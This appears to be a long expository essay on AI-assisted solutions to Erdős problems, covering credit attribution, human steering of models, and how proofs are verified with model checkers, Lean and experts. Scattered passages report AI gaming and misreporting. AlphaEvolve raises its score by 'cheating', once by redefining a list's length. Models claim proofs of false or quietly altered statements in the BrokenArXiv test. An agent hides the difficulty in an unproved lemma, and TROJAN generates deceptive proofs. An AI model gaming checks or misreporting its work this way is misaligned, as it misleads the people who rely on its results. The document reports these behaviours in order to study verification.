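Tian and Narayanan's stages overlap with López-Corona's roles, but the stages describe how a result came about, while the roles describe the participants. Tian and Narayanan say explicitly that their scheme does not assign credit. A result can therefore have a strong record at one stage and a weak one at another without anyone having to decide whose name goes first.

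They also refuse to split a result into percentages, such as 70 percent AI and 30 percent human. Such a number has no stable meaning until someone decides what to measure. Time, length of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can each give a different split. On problem 1196, for instance, people spent more time than the model did, but the model supplied the idea that solved the problem.

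Contributions also depend on one another. A person may reduce a problem to a simpler one, a model may then prove the key lemma, and the person may use that lemma to finish the proof. The theorem needs both contributions, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit into shares. Tian and Narayanan prefer to describe the main components and who or what produced each one. They would prominently mention even a short lemma if it overcame the main obstacle.

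A paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami shows why it helps to describe the components separately instead of giving a single percentage for the whole paper. It proves the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a single bit computed from some data can reveal about a noisy copy of that data. AI systems produced that proof under the authors' general direction. The paper also extends the question to several bits, and for that part the authors chose the constructions, decided what to compute and interpreted the evidence.

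Tian and Narayanan also discuss a case that raises the question of responsibility. Papailiopoulos asked about the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits, and steered a group of AI agents towards an answer accurate to within a hundredth of a bit. The agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's work and drafted the paper. Papailiopoulos later said that he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan tentatively rate the reasoning A-0 and treat the result as provisional. In López-Corona's terms, he made a conceptual contribution by asking the question, but had limited authority to endorse the answer. Giving him no credit because he couldn't check everything would be harsh, since he did more than forward prompts.

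### Van Doorn's accounting

Wouter van Doorn gives AI most of the credit for many of his recent papers. In 2024 he took six months' leave from his job to work on mathematics, partly because he expected models to become better at it than he was and wanted to finish some projects while he could still call them his own. He now tells Quanta Magazine that current models are clearly better than he is.

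But he also says the proofs he eventually writes are simpler, more general and easier to read than what ChatGPT gave him. If he is right, he adds a good deal. A more general theorem covers cases the original left out, and a simpler proof can reveal which assumptions the argument needs.

Under Guo's subtraction, van Doorn would get no credit for the original ideas, which he doesn't claim, but could keep credit for the simplification and generalisation. However, he compares his proofs with the ones ChatGPT first produced, while Guo would compare them with what a standard tool could produce if someone also asked it to simplify and generalise. Van Doorn's proofs might still be better by that comparison, but his remark doesn't establish that.

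Under López-Corona's scheme, van Doorn's work is clearly interpretive, and he can endorse the argument because he has understood and rebuilt it. López-Corona also discusses Weinreich's suggestion that anyone who demonstrates an authoritative understanding of an idea might co-own it. That would make van Doorn a co-owner of ideas he says are not his. López-Corona finds the suggestion valuable but incomplete, because people who maintain software or formalise proofs also deserve credit, even when they don't understand the whole result.

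Trombetti would probably say that van Doorn is too modest. Trombetti calls it "a real intellectual contribution" when a mathematician turns fifty pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument that others can reuse. Van Doorn seems to give most weight to whoever had the idea. Someone who gives more weight to making an argument clear and reusable could accept every fact in his account and still give him much more credit.

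### Fifty problems, one answer

A made-up case shows how much subtraction and division by role can differ. A hobbyist copies 50 open problems from a public list and gives each to a model with the same prompt. The model claims to have solved 20. She can't follow the proofs, so she has fresh instances of the model criticise them and keeps the only proof that survives. Software formalises that proof in Lean, which accepts it. She emails specialists until one replies. The specialist confirms that the Lean statement matches the problem, finds no earlier solution, and rewrites the twelve-page proof in four pages.

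Her success says little about her skill in choosing problems. DeepMind's agent solved 9 of 353 problems in May, or about 2.5 percent. If her model had the same chance with each problem, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 9/353)^50 ≈ 0.73.

So a person who picked problems blindly would succeed nearly three times out of four. The hobbyist's odds may be better or worse, depending on the model and the problems, but readers need to know about her other 49 attempts to judge what she did. Collas likewise asks how many attempts OpenAI made to get its ten successes in August. Guo would give the hobbyist a little credit for publishing her failures, which could also save other people from repeating them. Trombetti has set up a public repository partly for that purpose.

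The table applies subtraction and division by role to each step. Its role column uses López-Corona's five categories and adds one from *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* for selecting problems and running a model.

| Step | Credit after subtraction | Entry in a record of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Stays with whoever posed it | Conceptual contribution by that person |
| Copying 50 problems from the list | None, unless she had a mathematical reason for her choice | Problem selection by the hobbyist |
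| Finding the proof | None for any person | Generative contribution by the model, which the hobbyist ran |
| Keeping one answer | None, because models did the criticism | Curating by the hobbyist |
| Formalising the proof | None, because software did it | Formal contribution by the software, at the hobbyist's request, and infrastructural contribution by the people who maintain Lean's library |
| Finding a specialist | None, because it isn't mathematical work | No obvious category |
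| Checking the statement and the literature | Some for the specialist, who takes responsibility for the result | Interpretive contribution by the specialist, with authority to endorse the theorem |
| Rewriting the proof | Whatever goes beyond tidying it up | Interpretive contribution by the specialist |

The specialist's check is necessary because a checked proof establishes only the formal statement under its assumptions, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. Separate evidence is needed to show whether that statement matches the original problem, whether the result is new or important, and what people contributed. The hobbyist could truthfully vouch that Lean had accepted a certain file, but not much more.

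Subtraction leaves the hobbyist with close to nothing because it depends on what would have happened without her mathematical input. A record of roles names her several times because it lists what people actually did. A better model can therefore change the result of the subtraction without changing the record. A hiring committee would learn more about her mathematical ability from the subtraction, but someone trying to reproduce the result, or to find out who can answer questions about it, would need the record. Neither method gives much recognition to her emails to specialists, although the proof might have stayed unread without them. Thanks in the acknowledgments might be about right for those emails, as it often is for people who bring collaborators together.

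Suppose the hobbyist also reads the failed attempts and notices that one of the other problems is a restatement of the solved one, so the same proof solves both. The record then includes a conceptual contribution, and she can vouch for the connection if she can explain it. Guo might credit her with a decisive observation. But finding links between distant areas is one of the seven strengths on Guo's list, so someone would first have to consider whether a standard tool would also have found the connection.

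## How much the human steering changes the result

How much credit a hobbyist deserves beyond the model's share depends partly on whether someone else, or an unattended program, would have got the same proof from the same model. If so, the hobbyist did little more than start the run. But if some people's prompts, objections or choices of problem lead to proofs that others miss, steering is a skill and those people have contributed something. The evidence comes from a few well-documented cases, some large automated runs and a handful of controlled tests.

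### Hiding the difficulty

Liam Price and Kevin Barreto began by giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's site, according to Scientific American. They later hid from the model that a problem was open, which Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting."

Each part of Price and Barreto's method could help for a different reason. Batches give the model more chances to get a problem it can solve. Hiding a problem's status may keep the model from giving up early. A fresh instance used as a critic may be less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. They didn't run the same problems without these measures, so it's unclear which measures contributed to their successes.

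*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the pair's wording. The system it describes, also called h1, is a harness, software that gives a model tools and keeps it working. It has the model write a proof in Lean, returns Lean's error messages, and asks it to try again until the proof passes or the money runs out. The study compared one-line prompts with detailed ones on six Erdős problems, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of $150 per attempt. A single attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six attempts with the short ones.

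The detailed prompts tell the model that a problem may be open but that this is irrelevant. They include the story of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. A second model, which summarises each failed attempt for the next one, has instructions never to describe the problem as open or impossible. This supports Barreto's hunch that models give up too easily on problems they think are unsolved. But the detailed prompts also explain the tools and set rules for valid proofs, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the encouragement.

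The test does show that the wording of a prompt can change whether a model finds a proof. But once someone has written a good prompt, anyone can paste the same encouragement above a different problem, as Hacker News readers did with Price's prompt for problem 1196. The person who worked out the wording deserves some credit for it, but someone who copies it is only running the model.

### Problem 728

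Erdős Problem 728 asks how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes in detail how people and AI systems solved it.

On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. But the problem statement on Bloom's site was vague. For example, if a and b can be arbitrarily large, the excess can be enormous for uninteresting reasons. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but nobody could be sure Erdős had intended that reading. After some discussion, the forum agreed on the intended reading and classed the proof as a partial result.

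The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to cover the version the forum had identified. The model's answer was that it could, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof from that answer. The theorem requires a and b to be at least εn and at most (1 − ε)n, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. Under that condition, for any two positive multiples of log n, the excess lies between them in infinitely many examples.

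The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which makes the excess k. The condition then holds exactly when the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. One can check this for each prime p separately. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times p divides the second number equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p.

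For k = 2 and m = 4, the condition requires 15 to divide 70, which fails because 3 divides 15 but not 70. In base 3, 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries. For k = 2 and m = 5, the condition requires 21 to divide 252, which it does. In base 3, 5 is written 12, and adding it to itself produces two carries, so 252 is divisible by 9.

The proof therefore requires an m that produces many carries in every small prime base, with none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. A counting argument shows that, for any large enough M, some m between M and 2M satisfies both requirements for all of these primes at once. Neither requirement is needed for primes greater than 2k.

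For a while, some participants believed that the second proof relied on a mathematical observation by a person. Barreto said that it didn't, and Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" after feedback on an initial attempt. That feedback turned a partial result into a full one. Barreto could pass it on without having a mathematical idea of his own, but people on the forum had to notice that the problem was vague and work out what Erdős probably meant, so the most important steering came from them. A hobbyist working alone might well have stopped on 4 January with a valid proof of the wrong statement.

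People also directed the work that followed. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof. Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to turn it into a readable argument, checked the details by hand and rewrote parts of the text. Other forum participants produced their own versions with various AI tools. Tao found this rapid rewriting more interesting than the solution. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he judged the final version close to acceptable as a research paper.

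The proof itself was less surprising. Carl Pomerance, who had published on closely related questions in 2015, said on 11 January that a change to his earlier argument should give a similar result, and then wrote it up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls the problem minor. Tao pointed out that a sensible version of the question had existed for only a few months, which helps explain why nobody had answered it. Within five days of the formal proof, AI systems had autonomously solved two related problems, 729 and 401, which can also be solved by modifying the same argument.

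### Running the machine unattended

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* shows what a model can do when nobody comments on its attempts. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran their agent on all 353 Erdős problems that a public collection had already stated in Lean. For each problem, the agent received the statement with a placeholder for the proof and had up to 3,000 working sessions to fill it.

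In each session, a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the Lean file and used the error messages to fix its mistakes. Ten copies shared a pool of incomplete proofs. A cheaper model compared these proofs seven at a time and rated them much as chess players are rated, and the copies mostly built on the highest-rated ones. The copies could also send small gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for proving statements in Lean.

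The agent solved nine formal statements at a few hundred dollars each. These cover fewer than nine entries on Bloom's list, because two pairs are parts of the same problem and two others are variants. The cost also leaves out most of the money spent on the 344 failures, which were needed to find out which problems the agent could solve.

Even here, people had to settle what some of the questions meant. Problem 125 asks about the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers it contains. That share can keep fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians use several definitions of density. The agent first found a proof under one definition. People then changed the statement to "lower density", and the agent solved the corrected version too. Something similar happened with part of problem 741. As with problem 728, people's main contribution after the first answer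 was to correct the question.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a much simpler agent on the nine solved problems. It used copies of Gemini working separately with Lean's error messages, without the shared pool, ratings or AlphaProof. Over 100 attempts per problem, it solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest. With smaller Gemini models, the same agent solved none. On these problems, choosing a strong model mattered more than any of the added components.

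A later comparison suggests that better models can also achieve more than better software around a model. DeepMind's agent had proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or 9 percent. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave the same conjectures to three general-purpose models, with one run each and a $50 limit per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 percent, GPT-5.5 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. The software also differed, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the models. Nobody guided the models through the problems.

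The DeepMind study also found a limit to what instructions can do. On problems it failed to solve, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even though the prompt told it not to. A prompt can keep a model working without getting it to address the main difficulty. A person who understood the mathematics could have pointed this out and suggested another route, but the study didn't test whether that would have helped.

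### Choosing well and asking well

Benjamin Grayzel put more thought into his choice of problem than Price and Barreto did at the start. He had majored in mathematics and government at Dartmouth College and was studying for a master's degree in computer science. He chose problem 659 because he could understand it, thought a solution would be fairly easy to check, and believed few people had worked on it. He found its original source in the back pages of a library book.

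The problem asks for an arrangement of points on a plane with unusually few different distances between them, but with at least three among any four points. Six four-point shapes break the second rule, including the square, which has only two distances, its side and its diagonal. Mathematicians had already proposed a suitable grid of points and ruled out five of the shapes. According to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem*, Gemini 3 Pro's solution ruled out the sixth.

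Grayzel had AI check the answer over several rounds, worked through the parts he could follow, and took it to two Dartmouth professors. One of them, Peter Winkler, said that Grayzel "chose the problem wisely". This seems fair, since the problem was one short step from a solution and its answer could be checked. Choosing it took some mathematical judgement, which random batches don't require. But the model found the missing step, and a program that tried every problem on the list would have reached number 659 without any judgement. A good choice of problem saves money and experts' time, but it matters less as runs become cheaper.

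Some results also need further work after the first success. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth released a note called *Claude's Cycles*. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026) cites the note and studies how to divide the one-way links of a three-dimensional grid with joined opposite faces into loops that each visit every point exactly once. Another preprint from March 2026 is called *Completing Claude's Cycles*, and *LEAP* (2026) thanks Michael Brenner, Honghao Lin, David Woodruff and Vahab Mirrokni for an informal proof of the even case. Even a full record of the first exchange with the model would therefore leave out part of how the problem was solved.

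The most detailed study of steering involved experts. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians for three months as they ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites a computer program to raise its score on a test the user sets. For example, a user might ask for a program that packs spheres around a central one, and define the score as the number of spheres it fits.

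The hard part was setting the right test. AlphaEvolve often found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and once it redefined what the length of a list meant. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another was looking for the fewest flat surfaces that would slice every edge of a shape, but AlphaEvolve stalled because the score did not measure whether it was getting closer. The mathematician suggested giving points for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99 percent is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a heavy penalty for every missed edge. Each suggestion required understanding either the mathematics or the system.

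This is good evidence that steering can be a real skill when the person has to define success. It applies less to someone who takes a problem from Bloom's list, because the list already states what a solution must prove, though it sometimes does so badly. The study by Bäuerle and colleagues was qualitative, based on interviews with the participants and analysis of their messages, and it had no comparison group and no lay users. All 11 participants were faculty or senior researchers, and they could ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help.

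Some of this skill is already built into software. Experts had learned that AlphaEvolve did better on the sphere problem when they asked it to improve a time-limited search rather than to give the positions of the spheres directly. The developers put this and similar advice into an assistant that helps new users set up their experiments. Another assistant looks for common ways of cheating before a run begins. A beginner using these tools benefits from expert steering without having learned how to steer.

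In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) still advise researchers to give as much direction as they can, including which approaches have already failed. They describe five levels of AI use, from none to an agent that works alone for hours while a researcher "steers" and "audits". At the second level, where the researcher asks a chatbot, they expect the researcher to do the core intellectual work. Price used a chatbot for problem 1196, but the model did the core work. The kind of tool a person uses therefore doesn't reliably show how much they contributed.

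### Skill, persistence, selection and luck

A hobbyist who gets a proof from a language model may have steered the model skilfully, kept trying after others would have stopped, picked a problem that was easy for the model, or been lucky. All of these can be partly true at once, and they support different amounts of credit.

Luck matters because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, extra runs showed that models resolved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts, as Adamczewski and Bloom report. Suppose that the true chance of success on a problem is one in three. Someone who tries once will probably fail, but someone who tries ten times has about a 98 percent chance of at least one success:

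1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.98.

Persistence can therefore make up for bad luck, but software can keep trying for longer than people can. In the h1 tests, one successful attempt ran for 95 hours and another went through 1,123 rounds of summarising and starting again. A long attempt can also cost less per success than repeated short ones. On five Erdős problems, one extended h1 attempt succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 75.4 percent and $191 for three attempts with DeepMind's simple agent.

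Moalla and colleagues also measured how much the software around a model can add. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding tool, 73 with h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself, which also makes the model continue after a failed check. The model was the same each time, so how people set it up affected the result. But none of these changes gave it a mathematical idea, and a hobbyist could get the same benefit by downloading suitable software.

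Selection can make steering look more effective than it is, because most failures go unreported. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that tracks attempts on Erdős problems. The database showed a success rate of 1 to 2 percent in January 2026, mostly on easier problems. At that time, Tao noticed that solutions with more AI involvement tended to be simpler. He attributed this partly to selection, because automatic runs can cover hundreds of obscure problems, while people concentrate on harder ones. He thought harder problems still needed a person to plan the overall strategy. Three months later, GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture in problem 1196 without a person's plan.

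The h1 tests compare prompts and software, and the AlphaEvolve study observes experts, but neither sets experts against lay users on the same problems. An experiment that did so would fix a list of open problems in advance and use the same model and spending limit throughout. It would assign each problem at random to one of four conditions:

- The model gets one fixed prompt and no further help.
- The model gets the same prompt, followed by stock replies such as "check this again".
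- A hobbyist steers the model.
- A specialist in the area steers the model.

The stock replies would be sent as often as the hobbyists' and specialists' messages. If the stock replies worked as well as the hobbyists' comments, the hobbyists would be adding persistence but not skill. If the specialists did better than both the hobbyists and the stock replies, their knowledge would be helping. Repeated runs of the fixed prompt would show how much results vary by luck. To test whether the choice of problem matters, hobbyists and specialists could each choose problems from a longer list, and the experimenters could then run the fixed prompt on those choices and on a random sample. The experimenters would have to publish every attempt, and the judges should not know which condition produced each proof.

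The experiment would need many problems because success is so rare. Suppose the unassisted model solves 2.5 percent of them, about the rate in the DeepMind study, and skilled steering doubles this to 5 percent. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 900 problems in each condition. At $300 per problem, each condition would cost about $270,000, excluding pay for people's time. With easier problems, where steering raised the success rate from 30 to 45 percent, about 160 per condition would be enough. But the result might not apply to the hardest problems, where a specialist's ideas could make the most difference.

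## Whether a non-specialist can show that a proof is correct

A hobbyist who gets a proof from a model still has to show that it is correct, and many can't read it well enough to tell. They can ask other models to check it, have software translate it into Lean, or persuade an expert to read it.

### Asking other models

Liam Price checked answers by giving them to a fresh instance of the same chatbot. An early version of QED, an open-source system for proving open problems, worked in much the same way, using one model to write proofs and then, in separate calls, to check them. *QED* (2026) reports that the checker often missed subtle flaws because it had the same reasoning tendencies as the writer. A new conversation hides the earlier reasoning from the checker, but the same model is still likely to accept the same kinds of flawed argument.

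Idrissi finds it useful when different models raise objections to a proof, but doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation that the proof is correct, because their errors are not independent. Models learn from much of the same text, so when one misses a mistake, another is more likely to miss it too. Idrissi also worries about mistakes that are easy to miss because the mathematics around them is sensible, such as an unnoticed extra hypothesis or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold.

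Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that 25 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct, and that a checker accepts 90 percent of correct proofs and 10 percent of wrong ones. It will accept about 23 correct proofs and 98 wrong ones, so a proof that passes has only a 19 percent chance of being correct. Now add a second checker that is equally good. If its errors are independent of the first one's, the two will both accept about 20 correct proofs and 10 wrong ones, and the chance rises to 68 percent. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the probability that both accept a given wrong proof is

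0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0325

instead of 0.01. They will both accept about 32 wrong proofs, and a proof that passes both has only about a 40 percent chance of being correct.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured the 0.25 correlation for two models judging the same claims. Both models accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove their blind spot. The correlation may be higher when one model judges what another has written, which is what a hobbyist asks it to do.

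The assumption that a checker accepts only 10 percent of wrong proofs is probably too optimistic. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell valid model-written proofs from invalid ones. The strongest models mostly scored between 60 and 65 out of 100 on a measure that is high only if a model both accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. A model that accepted 90 percent of the valid proofs and 52 percent of the invalid ones would score about 63. The models struggled mostly with rejecting invalid proofs, and several accepted far too many.

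Unanimous approval is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models mark solutions to olympiad problems. When all three passed a solution, human graders agreed 85.5 percent of the time, so about one approved solution in seven was not good enough. The models also had a correct proof and a marking scheme to compare each solution with, which nobody has for an open problem.

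Repeating the criticism until no objections remain can lead the model to hide an error better instead of removing it. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-criticism loop called TROJAN, which generates deceptive proofs for testing checkers. A hobbyist's loop is meant to produce a correct proof, but it also stops when the critic raises no more objections.

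Having models check proofs is still worthwhile. Nature reported that the best entry in the second round of First Proof came from a team at ETH Zurich, whose system vetted or improved ChatGPT's answers before submitting them. It solved six of the ten problems.

### When the statement is false

A model can also save everyone trouble by reporting that it has failed, which models often didn't do until recently. *Euston* (2026) explains that training to solve problems rewards a model only when it produces an answer, so a model given a false statement tends to "prove" it.

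*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test called BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted, such as disproved conjectures. A model gets no points for claiming a proof, one for silently changing the statement and proving something else, two for admitting that it changed the statement or could not prove it, and three for recognising that the statement is false. A model that always declined to answer would score 66.7 percent. The table gives some of the scores for autumn 2026.

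| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon's October score means that at least two in five of its answers earned one point or none. In those answers it claimed to prove either the false statement or an altered version of it. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, never claimed to prove the false statement in its 168 answers to the August questions. It recognised the statement as false in 77 and said it could not find a proof in the other 91.

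The choice of model therefore matters a lot to someone who can't read the answer. A claimed proof from GPT-6 Astra is much better evidence than one from most models a hobbyist could have used in the spring. But a model that falsely claimed a proof 1 percent of the time would still have about an 18 percent chance of making no false claims in the 168 answers, even if those answers were independent. That rate would be harmless to someone with a single problem, but someone who ran 1,000 problems and solved 25 might also get around ten false proofs.

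BrokenArXiv also tests only whether a model claims to prove false statements, so a model that never does this can still give a faulty proof of a true one. The models receive a single request with no follow-up, whereas a hobbyist may press a model for hours after it says it can't find a proof.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem, the definitions it uses and a proof. People and AI systems usually write the proof as a list of tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build the detailed argument. A core program called the kernel then checks every step of that argument and rejects it if any step is invalid, so nobody has to trust the author of the tactics.

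A file can still mislead its readers, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks:

1. Blue double check marks next to a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted its proof, given everything the proof relies on. But one of the lemmas it relies on may be unfinished, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. The command `#print axioms` lists what the theorem ultimately assumes. Three standard axioms are harmless, while an entry called `sorryAx` reveals a gap somewhere.
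3. A tool called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches some bugs, and some tricks for adding a theorem without having the kernel check it.
4. A tool called comparator checks the proof against a separate "challenge" file, which someone trustworthy has written and which contains the statement without a proof. It confirms that the statements match, including all the definitions behind them, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode it runs several independently written kernels.

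The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends comparator whenever a proof might be deceptive. This is sensible even if nobody intends to cheat, since AlphaEvolve's users found that a system rewarded for passing a test may pass it without solving the intended problem.

A hobbyist who can install Lean can run all four checks without understanding the proof. They must still trust that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and the sealed environment in which it builds the proof work properly, and that no bug affects every kernel. These risks are small compared with the chance that a referee misses a gap in a long proof. A much larger risk is that the challenge file contains the wrong statement. According to the manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but "not whether it is the intended statement".

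### Proving the wrong thing

The twin prime conjecture makes a good example. It says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In Lean, one can write it like this:

`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)`

In words, for every whole number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. Since N can be as large as anyone likes, the pairs never run out. Suppose that the person or model writing the statement leaves out one condition, p > N:

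`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)`

The same p now works for every N, so p = 3 proves the statement, because 3 and 5 are both prime. The kernel accepts this proof and the list of axioms looks normal. If the challenge file has the same omission, comparator approves the proof too. The hobbyist then has a valid certificate for a theorem called "twin prime conjecture", but has proved only that at least one pair of twin primes exists.

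Real errors are often harder to spot. Lean has conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics, such as 3 − 5 = 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can look right and mean something else. Someone who knows the problem but not Lean may miss this, and a Lean user who doesn't understand the problem may not notice that a condition is missing.

Google DeepMind's public collection of Lean statements gives some idea of how common these errors are. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and reports that contributors have corrected 291 that were misstated. More than four in five of these errors arose when accurate wording was translated into Lean. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The maintainers also run automated provers on the collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs, they mostly find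 mistakes in the statements.

Sometimes the problem's original wording is at fault. In problem 978, Erdős asked whether infinitely many values f(n) of a polynomial of degree k are free of (k − 2)th powers. For k = 5, such a value is not divisible by the cube of any prime. But if 8 divides every value of f, none qualifies, and the answer is no for a reason unrelated to what Erdős wanted to know. Several attempts to formalise the problem exposed such gaps, and it now has extra conditions that rule them out. The first Lean proof for problem 728 had a similar weakness, since it settled only one reading of a vague question.

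Problem 124 was an early and very public example. On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had solved it in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* on the Lean community's forum, wrote that it had done so "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, replied that before everyone got excited, somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom did so a few hours later. The proof was correct and answered a question that Erdős had asked in 1997. But Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder version in a 1996 paper, and the proof did not seem to resolve that version. Bloom suspected that Erdős might have miswritten the question when he repeated it.

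The Lean statement was also flawed. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it included an unintended hypothesis. An extra hypothesis can make a theorem much weaker, but luckily the proof did not use this one. Checking the proof in Lean could not have shown that there was a harder version or that the hypothesis did not belong.

Even benchmark designers need someone who knows the problems. When Adamczewski and Bloom prepared their test of 68 conjectures, 17 of the problems had no statement in the DeepMind collection, so they used software to write one for each. Bloom then checked that each new statement matched the original problem. Where the collection had several versions of a problem, he chose the one that represented it best.

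### Getting a proof into Lean

Until recently, writing the Lean proof was too hard for most non-specialists. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) studied how people wrote such proofs in the summer of 2025. They gave seven participants six problems with written proofs and asked them to formalise the statements and the proofs. Each participant did three problems with any AI tools they liked and three without AI.

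Access to AI raised the probability of a correct formalisation by 30 percentage points, although with so few participants the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 10 to 50 points. Five of the participants did most of the work themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. Another, who reported limited experience in Lean and mathematics, left nearly everything to AI, edited the result only occasionally, and got one problem right.

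A few participants formalised a statement incorrectly and then gave a valid proof of the incorrect version. One problem asked for all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), meaning all x for which 12x leaves remainder 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are exactly the numbers of the form 5n + 2. One participant stated and proved only that every solution has this form, leaving out the claim that every such number is a solution. In another problem, about covering a small board with dominoes, the mathematics was simple and the hard part was stating the question in Lean.

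The study provides little evidence about what tools can do now, since it took place before coding agents became popular. It may also overestimate hobbyists' abilities, because everyone in it already knew some Lean. But the errors in the statements are still relevant, since a person with better software for writing proofs still has to decide which theorem to prove.

Software has become much better at the rest of the job. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven of its target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. The proof for problem 1196 took 3,988 lines, and those for problems 164 and 1217 took another 14,592. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours, so a hobbyist's success may depend on the choice of tool. A failure to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong. On Dekoninck and colleagues' September test, the best model proved only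 47 percent of a set of recent results in Lean, even though reviewers had already prepared the statements and left out any that seemed unreasonably hard to formalise.

A Lean certificate also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how its authors used Aristotle to formalise their results, including an argument that ChatGPT had drafted. After Aristotle had finished, they noticed that a rule in the draft did not always give different outputs for different inputs, which the argument needed it to do. Puzzled that the formal proof was nevertheless complete, they translated it back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked. A hobbyist who couldn't read the argument might have published a flawed proof of a true theorem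 alongside a valid Lean file.

Some systems try to spare users from writing Lean. *LeanSide* (2026) lets people write proofs in ordinary language and uses Lean to check them. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from its user studies and found that LeanSide very rarely passed an incorrect or incomplete one. But it marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. Approval from such a system is therefore more reliable than an objection, the opposite of Idrissi's experience with chatbots.

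### Persuading an expert

Mathematicians traditionally establish that a proof is correct by having someone competent read it. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people who can't verify a model's output ask the model to check it, and the output "grows and grows". The resulting papers are 100 to 200 pages long, and nobody is likely to read them.

Suppose someone spends ten minutes of their own time and $300 on computing to produce a 150-page paper. A specialist who reads four pages an hour would need 37.5 hours to check it, which is about a working week and 225 times as long as the person spent. At $60 an hour, the checking would cost $2,250, but referees usually work for free, so the person who produced the paper doesn't pay for it.

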